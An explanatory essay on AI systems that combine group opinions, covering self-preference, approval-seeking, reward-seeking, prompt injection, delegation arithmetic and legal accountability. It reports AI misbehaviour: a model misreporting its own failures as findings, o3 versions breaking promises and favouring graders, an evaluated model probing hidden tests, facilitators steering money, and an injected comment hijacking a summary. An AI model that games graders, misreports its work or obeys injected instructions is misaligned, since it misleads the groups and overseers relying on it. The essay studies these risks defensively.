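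These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which more capable models favoured their own output as much as weaker ones did, and sometimes more. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On such tasks, an aggregator that favoured AI work over an employee's would often choose the worse version.

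A model may also miss errors in its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited response length so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If the same model had to weigh its report against a colleague's, it might well make the same mistake.

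Suppose a member's memo and an AI's memo reach opposite conclusions in 100 cases, and the member is right in 60. An aggregator that cannot tell which is right, but picks the AI's memo 78% of the time, will be right in about 44 cases. Tossing a coin would give the right answer in about 50, and always following the member would give it in 60. The preference for the AI's memo may be weaker when memos differ in substance, since the product descriptions used to measure it drew on the same facts.

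In a public consultation, the same preference could lead an aggregator to give more weight to residents who had a chatbot polish their comments than to those who wrote their own. A council can test this by having an AI rewrite some of the comments without changing their content, then running the aggregator on both versions. If the rewritten points become more prominent, the aggregator is giving weight to style.

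If one model contributes and another combines the contributions, the second can't favor its own text, but it may still favor AI writing in general. Rewriting every contribution in the same style may reduce both preferences. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting two answers in one style cut models' preference for their own by a third to a half. Rewriting can lose details, however, so contributors should check the rewritten versions. A small panel can avoid rewriting by having people and AI fill in the same short form, with one line each for the conclusion, the evidence and its source.

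## When the aggregator has aims of its own or is manipulated

An aggregator can also mislead a group if it aims at something other than the group's best judgment. Random errors partly cancel over many decisions, but a wrong aim biases every decision in the same direction. When a model summarises residents' comments on a proposed bypass for a council, for example, the wrong aim could come from the model's training, its owner or the residents themselves.

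| Source of the wrong aim | What could happen to the summary |
|---|---|
| The training target, such as approval | It pleases most readers because it plays down the dispute over the route |
| The owner's interests | It favours the route preferred by the officials who bought the system |
| A goal that training produced by accident | It covers whatever a checker is likely to look at and neglects the rest |
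| A participant | It reports strong support because one comment contained an instruction to say so |

The council can ask its supplier what the training rewarded and what instructions the model has been given, but the supplier may not know about a goal that nobody chose.

### Training for approval

Developers often train models on people's ratings, partly because ratings are available immediately, while the truth may take years to emerge. The Habermas Machine, for instance, keeps the drafts it predicts members will rank highest. But members can approve of a process that has steered their decision.

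In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own rules for facilitating discussions, based on transcripts of three-person conversations, the participants' feedback and the outcomes. A second model, calibrated against 20 human annotators, compared what the facilitator would say under the new and old rules, and its preferences helped determine which rules were kept.

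The finished facilitator ran 462 live conversations. Participants felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction than earlier groups whose facilitators had followed hand-written instructions. In one task, groups had to agree on which charity would receive a donation. The researchers measured whether the groups agreed and how members felt about the discussion. A facilitator that nudged every group towards the same charity could have scored just as well.

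Approval can also differ from accuracy when there is a right answer. In the hiring task, Córdova and colleagues found that participants rated a facilitator that addressed the whole group as more usable than one that messaged members privately, although the two were equally effective.

A system that predicts approval may also predict it better for some people than for others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes simulated members of the Swiss parliament, built from their votes and speeches. For each party, a language model drafted statements and the system kept the draft that the party's simulated members rated highest on average. To test the simulation, the researchers compared its ratings of party press releases with ratings based on what the same politicians had said about the same bills. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the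 right-wing Swiss People's Party. If a committee with members from both parties used such a system, it would choose drafts by a measure that was much more accurate for one party than for the other.

### How facilitators moved charity money

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested AI facilitators with groups of three that helped divide $7,200 in real money among nine charities. The two experiments had 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice. In each of three rounds, members saw three charities, privately proposed a split, discussed it in a chatroom for up to five minutes, and privately gave a final split. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

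The first experiment compared three small models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini). The second, with 675 participants, used only Gemini. One version of the facilitator summarised the discussion, and another stepped in when it detected a problem such as hasty agreement or a silent member. Each group also had one round without a facilitator.

| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
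|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement during discussion (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Change in the share for the Global Fund for Women | | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The differences in agreement could be due to chance, but the shifts in money probably are not (p < 0.001). That holds even allowing for the number of charities and facilitators compared, though the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. With three charities in a round, the average share is a third, so a shift of 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. A measure of agreement cannot detect such a shift, because three people who all choose 40/40/20 agree exactly as much as three who all choose 50/30/20.

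The facilitators were told to be neutral, and the summarising one was also told not to suggest amounts. Nothing in the results suggests that Gemini had an aim concerning women's charities. From the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators repeated splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, which made those splits seem more established. The shifts also tended to be larger for charities on which unaided groups varied more. The summarising facilitator had plenty of opportunity to influence the discussion, since it wrote an average of 186 words per round, compared with 128 from the three members together.

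Participants preferred the rounds with a facilitator, and many said it had made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before. Parisi and colleagues also report that people trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators shifted how the money was allocated. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself, because the questionnaires did not ask about trust in the process, and ratings of satisfaction and feeling heard were no higher with a facilitator. Still, an organiser who relied on members' reactions would have had no reason to suspect that the facilitator had changed the result.

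The study had no human facilitators, who might also have shifted the split of money by repeating proposals. Its discussions were short, and members often agreed closely even without help, so facilitators had little room to improve agreement. Unlike the hiring task, this one had no right answer, so the results show that the AI changed the split but not whether the new split was better or worse.

### An owner with other interests

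An owner can give an aggregator a different aim without retraining it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), researchers used instructions to make an AI assistant pursue a hidden incentive and manipulate the people it was advising. Some participants saw annotations pointing out the manipulation, while others used an ordinary chat window. Before revealing the incentive, the researchers asked all the participants what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve.

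A committee could ask its members the same question about its aggregator, but it should not expect them to detect a subtle bias. Many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial thought a recommendation was mainly their own when the agent had steered it.

A supplier that wants its contract renewed has an ordinary commercial reason to produce summaries that please the customer. Parisi and colleagues warn that facilitators may come to serve the organisers of a discussion rather than its participants. If a housing department buys a tool to summarise complaints about its own work, tenants have good reason to ask who wrote the tool's instructions.

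### Goals that nobody chose

Much of the training of current models uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The developers want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

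Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows the wishes of its grader or those of its users or developers. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The model is *reward-seeking* if each copy does what it learned the grader wanted.

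The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. The documents were mostly about trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as the run went on, although the trend was weak on some tasks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the model's responses changed comparatively little over the run.

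In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to complete its task.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of these documents, so believing that the grader rewarded task completion did not make it less honest. However, believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest.

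An aggregator that seeks graders' approval might do well on everything it expects them to check and be careless elsewhere. For example, if graders in training had rewarded clear conclusions, it might report a settled view for a committee that was evenly split. Asking members to rate its summaries would not necessarily help, because it would then seek their approval too.

The study is only indirect evidence about aggregators, because none of its tests involved combining people's opinions. It covered one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The results show that training can produce such a goal and strengthen it, not that any aggregator on the market has it. But newer models still exploit their graders in some settings. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which GPT-5.6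 Sol tried to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

Models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so good test results are weaker evidence of how an aggregator will behave in ordinary use.

### Members who game the input

A perfectly faithful aggregator can still give a bad result if members misreport their views. Suppose five members estimate a project's cost at £38, £39, £40, £41 and £42 million, and the group adopts the average, £40 million. The member who believes £42 million can raise the average to that figure by reporting £52 million. If the group used the median instead, the result would stay at £40 million. When all members want the group's figure to be as close as possible to their own estimate, nobody can gain by misreporting if the group uses the median.

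In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that when three or more options can win, any rule for choosing one winner from ranked ballots sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot, unless it always follows the same voter. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether AI voters exploit such opportunities. It uses a program that tries every ballot a voter could cast and finds the ones that would get that voter a better result. A committee could run a similar check on its past votes to see how often its rule would have rewarded a dishonest ballot.

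When the aggregator is a language model, members can also try to manipulate it through *prompt injection*, which means hiding an instruction in material that the model is supposed to treat only as information. For example, a resident might end a comment on the bypass with a line telling the system to report that most people support it. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, Contet and colleagues, 2025) studies this weakness in models that write consensus statements. A model receives its instructions and the comments as one stream of text and may confuse them, whereas a human clerk would recognise the line as odd and ignore it.

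Software that removes suspicious instructions will not stop someone who argues well for something false. *When Collaboration Fails* reports that one dishonest AI agent lowered the accuracy of a group of agents through confident, misleading arguments, without any injected commands. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) examines a setup closer to a committee with an aggregator. One model reads five opinions and makes the decision, but some of the contributors have secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The participants in both studies were AI agents, so the results don't show how often people would try this or succeed.

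Members might also learn to exploit a facilitator's habits. If the facilitator repeats every proposal, as those in the charity experiments often did, a member can open with an extreme figure and have an apparently neutral party repeat it.

### When a biased aggregator is still worth using

People routinely rely on advisers whose interests differ somewhat from their own. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give the example of a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay. The adviser's knowledge can be worth more than the fees. Economists have long studied the *delegation problem*, in which a principal (here the group) decides whether to hand control to a better-informed agent with different aims. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better by delegating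 than by asking the agent for advice, as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

The basic calculation is short if harm grows with the square of the error, so that an error twice as large does four times the harm. An AI's average squared error is the square of its bias plus the variance of its random errors. If the group has no bias of its own, it should delegate when

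bias² + AI's error variance < group's error variance.

Suppose a committee decides the size of grants. On average, the AI awards £2,000 more than the committee would if it knew everything relevant, and the AI's random errors have a standard deviation of £4,000. The committee is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of £10,000. With amounts in thousands of pounds, the AI's expected squared error on one grant is 2² + 4² = 20 and the committee's is 10² = 100, so the committee should delegate despite the AI's bias.

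If the grants come from one budget, the committee may care mainly about the error in the total. Over 25 grants, the AI's bias adds up to £50,000. Its random errors partly cancel, so the variance of their sum is 25 × 16 = 400. The AI's expected loss is therefore 50² + 400 = 2,900, while the committee's is 25 × 100 = 2,500, so delegating now has the higher expected loss.

| Grants from one budget | AI's expected loss | Committee's expected loss |
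|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 560 | 1,000 |
| 21 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 25 | 2,900 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 41,600 | 10,000 |

For n decisions, the AI's loss is n² × bias² + n × its error variance, while the group's loss is n × the group's error variance. The bias term grows faster than the variance terms as n increases, so even a small bias eventually outweighs any advantage in accuracy. With these figures, the two losses are equal at 21 grants.

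The errors do not always add up in this way. If the 25 decisions were doses for 25 different patients, an overdose for one would not make another patient's overdose worse. The total loss would be the sum of the separate losses, 25 × 20 = 500 for the AI and 2,500 for the group, so delegating would be better for any number of patients. The grant calculation also assumes that the group is unbiased and that its errors on different decisions are unrelated. A committee that is itself £2,000 too generous on every grant would do worse than the AI for any number of grants.

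#### Limiting or measuring the bias

A group can sometimes remove a bias by restricting what the AI decides. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, showed that when an agent has the same bias on every decision, the principal may do best to cap the weighted average of the agent's choices. The committee could set the total budget and let the AI divide it. The AI could then give one applicant more only by giving another less, so a uniform bias towards larger grants would not affect the total. This cap would not correct a bias towards particular applicants, such as those whose proposals a chatbot has polished.

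The committee could also measure the bias and subtract it. With these figures, it would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the £2,000 bias by checking about 35 past grants whose right size is now clear. On questions of value there is no right size to compare with, so the committee would first have to agree on some decisions to use as a standard.

Guessing the bias is a poor substitute. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, such as those about risk and sharing money, and to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to expect GPT-4o to choose as they had, and those with more AI experience predicted no better.

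He and colleagues show that because of this mistake, a better AI can leave people worse off. Suppose the committee above always perceives half of the AI's true bias. If the bias is £20,000, the committee perceives £10,000 and expects a loss of 116 from delegating one grant, so it decides for itself at a loss of 100. An update cuts the bias to £12,000. The committee now perceives £6,000 and expects a loss of 52, so it delegates, and its actual loss rises from 100 to 160.

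Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In such models, an agent that expects a veto can adjust its proposals to avoid one, which conceals some of what it knows. This matters less if an aggregator doesn't consider how the group will react, but one trained for approval might well consider it.

Herrmann and colleagues show that a group can rationally delegate every possible decision to an AI only if it expects that, on learning the AI's beliefs and priorities, it would come to agree with the AI's preferences. When the group delegates only a particular kind of decision, the AI's greater accuracy can make up for a substantial difference in aims. Herrmann and colleagues assume perfectly rational agents in their proofs and expect real systems to be harder to trust. A council could therefore reasonably let a somewhat biased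 aggregator estimate traffic on the bypass without letting it decide which roads to build.

### Safeguards and their limits

A group can publish the objective it has given the aggregator, including the rule for settling conflicts between members. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested whether this makes a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus received two people's ratings of five options and had to recommend one option for both. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating was different from the one that best protected the less satisfied person.

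| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Option Y | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

In this example the first rule chooses X and the second chooses Y. When Du told the models which rule to use, all three applied it perfectly in 250 test cases. When Du neither specified a rule nor said who should choose one, they recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time, and the pattern of choices differed between models. When the users reserved the decision for themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked which to use. A group can instruct the aggregator to do this in one sentence.

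These were numerical ratings, but a model that reads written opinions has to judge how strongly each person feels before it can apply any rule. A published objective also describes only what the group asked for. Some of the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested broke their own promises even though they had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The group should guard against an owner's interests by asking for the full instructions that the model receives, or by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

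Replacing the model with a fixed formula removes most of these problems. A median has no training target, is unaffected by instructions in the comments, and gives the same result to anyone who recalculates it. However, somebody still has to choose the formula, and members can manipulate the results of many formulas by misreporting their views. A formula also cannot interpret written comments, so a council with thousands of comments could have a model label each one in a separate run and then use a formula to count the labels. An injected instruction could then corrupt only the label of the comment containing it, not the whole summary.

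Using aggregators from different companies helps most when an aggregator might favour its owner's interests, since competing companies are unlikely to favour the same supplier or policy. It helps less against approval-seeking or reward-seeking, because the companies train their models in similar ways. It may not help at all against a misleading comment, because every model will read it.

Comparing outcomes with and without the AI can reveal whether it is steering a group's decisions, whatever the cause. Parisi and colleagues made this comparison for both where the money went and how closely members agreed. A group should assign the AI to cases at random. Otherwise, it may use the AI mainly on difficult cases and mistake the effects of their difficulty for the AI's influence.

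The main limit is the number of decisions this takes. If the share that groups give a charity varies by about 15 points from group to group, a test needs about 120 decisions with the AI and 120 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5.5-point shift. A single committee may need years to make that many, so suppliers or public bodies would have to pool their results. A committee working alone can at least rerun old cases with the names of two options swapped throughout the comments. If the summary is more favourable to an option under one name than under the other, the aggregator is responding to the name as well as to what people wrote.

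## Who answers for the decision

Suppose a five-member benefits panel follows an AI aggregate and wrongly stops a woman's disability payments. Each member can point out that the vote was 5–0, so no single vote made the difference. The supplier says the panel decided, because its contract describes the tool as advisory. The panel says it relied on a tool the department had chosen. All of this may be true, and it leaves the woman with nobody who will answer for the mistake.

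### When the nearest person takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. When a technical system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take control. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where they monitored the controls more than they used them. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze. The official investigators also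 listed poor training and confusing feedback from the aircraft among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Together, these rules make it likely that the pilot will be blamed when a handover goes wrong.

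In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's self-driving mode had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. The safety driver was at fault too, since police said she had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

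The manufacturer sometimes gets the blame instead of the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the press reported the accidents only after months of inquiry, and partly because the machine's display had indicated to operators that no dose had been delivered. A record of what the aggregator displayed when a panel made its decision would likewise make the panel's chair easier to defend.

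### Does a human overseer make a bad system acceptable?

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee their use. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and proposals from around the world. He argues that most research shows people cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe.

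Green illustrates the second point with a Wisconsin case from 2016. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, as long as its score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some. He argues that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have kept the score away from judges until the tool improved.

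Oversight rules also let an organisation take credit for a system and blame others for its errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although according to Green he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the companies had given them the system.

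Green proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it, with experimental evidence that its staff can oversee it. An elected or otherwise accountable body would then have to approve the plan in public. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. After a mistake, people would ask both whether the operator was careful and whether the agency should have adopted the system at all.

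Others hold that a named human decider is still the best safeguard. Nobody can fire an algorithm, fine it or make it explain itself to the person it harmed. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot be. A person who knows their name will be on the decision also has a reason to question it closely before adopting it. And the woman who lost her payments needs someone with the authority to restore them.

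Most of Green's evidence doesn't count against this reply, because it is about whether people catch errors. A named decider can be worth having even if, as in most bail cases, overrides make decisions less accurate. But the argument works only if the person had real power. A chair who must process 60 cases in an afternoon, with a tool she did not choose and cannot switch off, takes the blame for decisions she had little control over. The group therefore needs to name both the person who decides each case and the more senior person who approved the aggregator for that kind of case and can suspend it.

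### The law in the European Union in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require something similar for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override its output or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

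These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July.

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
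| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reject a wrong output, but it sets no minimum for how many they must catch. A supplier could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the clinic's doctors might still miss most errors. A group that wants to answer Green's criticism will have to measure how many errors its own members catch, for example by planting some in old cases.

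#### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already in force, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. These decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

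The rule can apply even to a supplier that only provides a number. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold banks scores estimating whether people would repay loans, and the banks decided whom to lend to. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

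According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court also wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the agency that understood the score could have declined to explain it. The case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring, Michalsons reports.

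In the benefits example, the ruling weakens the supplier's excuse that its tool is only advisory. If panels stop payments almost every time the aggregate recommends it, the supplier may still fall under Article 22. The panel cannot assume that its own vote keeps it outside the article either. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff took part but followed the scores. The rule concerns decisions about individuals, so it does not apply to a team that defers to an AI on next year's inflation rate.

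Green cites official guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. This is a problem for groups with a very accurate aggregator, because they should seldom overrule it. A panel could respond by overriding a few cases a month for appearances, which would harm the people in those cases. It would do better to have members study each case and record their own answers before they see the aggregate. If nobody is going to study the cases, the panel should treat its decisions as automated and make sure it has a legal basis for them.

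Article 22 may change. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission has proposed to weaken it from a prohibition with exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped that proposal. The member states settled their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the next step is negotiation with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing article stands until those negotiations finish.

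### How liability can push doctors to defer

A doctor accused of malpractice generally has to show that they took as much care as a competent colleague would have. An AI's output gives the patient's lawyer something to compare the doctor with. Bernstein and colleagues tested how this affects jurors in a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI* and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, and others that an AI had also missed the abnormality or had found it.

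Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. In that case, about 73% blamed the radiologist, according to AZmed, which sells radiology software. Bernstein concludes that missing something an AI has correctly found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Participants were also more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI than when the radiologist had disagreed with it, although the patient suffered the same harm.

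Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, so actual verdicts may differ. But doctors can respond to the fear of a lawsuit even if nobody sues. The safest course for a radiologist is to act on every alarm the AI raises, because patients rarely sue over an unnecessary test, while rejecting a correct alarm leaves written evidence against the radiologist.

By the rough estimate given earlier, that would have meant at least about 140 extra recalls in Grampian for every extra cancer found. If an AI is right in most disputes, the same fear of being sued could improve care by making doctors less stubborn. But the fear does not depend on how often the AI is right.

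Jurors see the one case in which the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, but not the hundreds in which the doctor correctly ignored a false alarm. The AI's error rates supply some of that missing information. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors in the experiment judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told these rates. A hospital that records whether the doctor or the AI was right when they disagreed will have those figures for its own patients.

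The order of work also affects how people judge the doctor. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a radiologist who made the same mistake under one of two workflows. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI's output and then with it. The second reading takes time, and a hospital should not add it only to impress a jury, but it also preserves the doctor's independent judgment.

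Patients can also seek compensation from the software's manufacturer. A revised EU directive on product liability, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so patients claiming under it won't have to prove negligence. They will generally still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. A person's benefit depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's totals often covered a whole year. The system spread each total evenly over the period and compared the fortnightly average with the earnings the person had reported.

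Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average over the year is A$500 a fortnight, so it looks as if she was working while she claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$175 in each of 13 fortnights. She receives a demand for A$2,275, although she owes nothing.

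Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for records. Under the new scheme, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they could not, or never saw the letter, the debt was still based on the average.

In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal put to ministers left the warning out, according to a royal commission that reported in 2023. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averages. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them.

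The government conceded in court in November 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It repaid what it had collected and later agreed to pay compensation. In 2024, five years after the scheme collapsed, Australia's Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them.

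Robodebt applied a fixed arithmetic rule, with no learned model and no panel of opinions to combine, so it was not an AI aggregate and is no evidence about how accurate language models are. The lessons that carry over concern the organisation around the system. The mistake lay in the rule, so an official who checked each calculation would have found the sums correct. This supports Green's view that someone has to examine the system as well as the cases. Checking a hundred random debts against real payslips would have exposed the problem within weeks. Successful appeals protected only the people who brought them, because nobody was obliged to ask how many others had suffered the same error.

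A language model could make this kind of failure harder to find. Anyone with a year's payslips could redo Robodebt's arithmetic, but a panel that reruns an old case through a model may get a different answer, especially if the supplier has updated the model since.

### What to record and whom to name

The benefits panel could have kept a record like this one.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The case file exactly as the aggregator received it, and a note that a hospital letter was missing |
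| Model | Supplier, version, instructions and threshold |
| Members' own answers | Three to stop the payments and two to continue, recorded before anyone saw the aggregate |
| Aggregate | Stop the payments, with the score and the summary that members saw |
| Dissent | One member says that the woman's condition has worsened since her last assessment |
| Override | None; the chair did not ask for a new assessment because the file seemed complete |
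| Person who decided the case | The panel's chair, who could have postponed it |
| Person responsible for the system | The department's director of benefits, who approved it for such cases and can suspend it |
| Appeal | To an officer from outside the panel, within a stated time |

This record would show that two members had doubts and that the file lacked a letter. It would also show that the chair could have waited, so she is answerable for the decision and cannot blame the aggregate. If the director had known that hospital letters often failed to reach the system, the director would bear most of the responsibility. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, similarly says that proving oversight under the AI Act takes more than an organisational chart. An organisation needs a named reviewer with defined powers, and a record of when the reviewer must step in and what happened when they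 did.

The panel should write down reasons even when it accepts the aggregate over members' objections. A member who objected for a good reason is better protected if the dissent is on file, though some members may not want it there in case a lawyer finds it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That is too short for many groups. A cancer missed by a British screening clinic may surface up to three years later. If the clinic kept its logs for only six months, it could by then have deleted the only evidence of what the AI showed. A group should keep its records until the outcome is known and the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed, within the limits privacy law sets on medical and other personal data.

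The woman also has to know that an AI was involved and that she can appeal. *Article 86* of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in many high-risk decisions. That right depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which has been postponed, so in practice she may have to wait until December 2027 to use it. The department can put the same information in its letter now.

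The officer who hears her appeal should look at the evidence before seeing the aggregate, and should not simply run the case through another model, which may well make the same mistake. If she wins, the officer should send the reason to the director, who then has to search for other people whose payments stopped because a hospital letter was missing.
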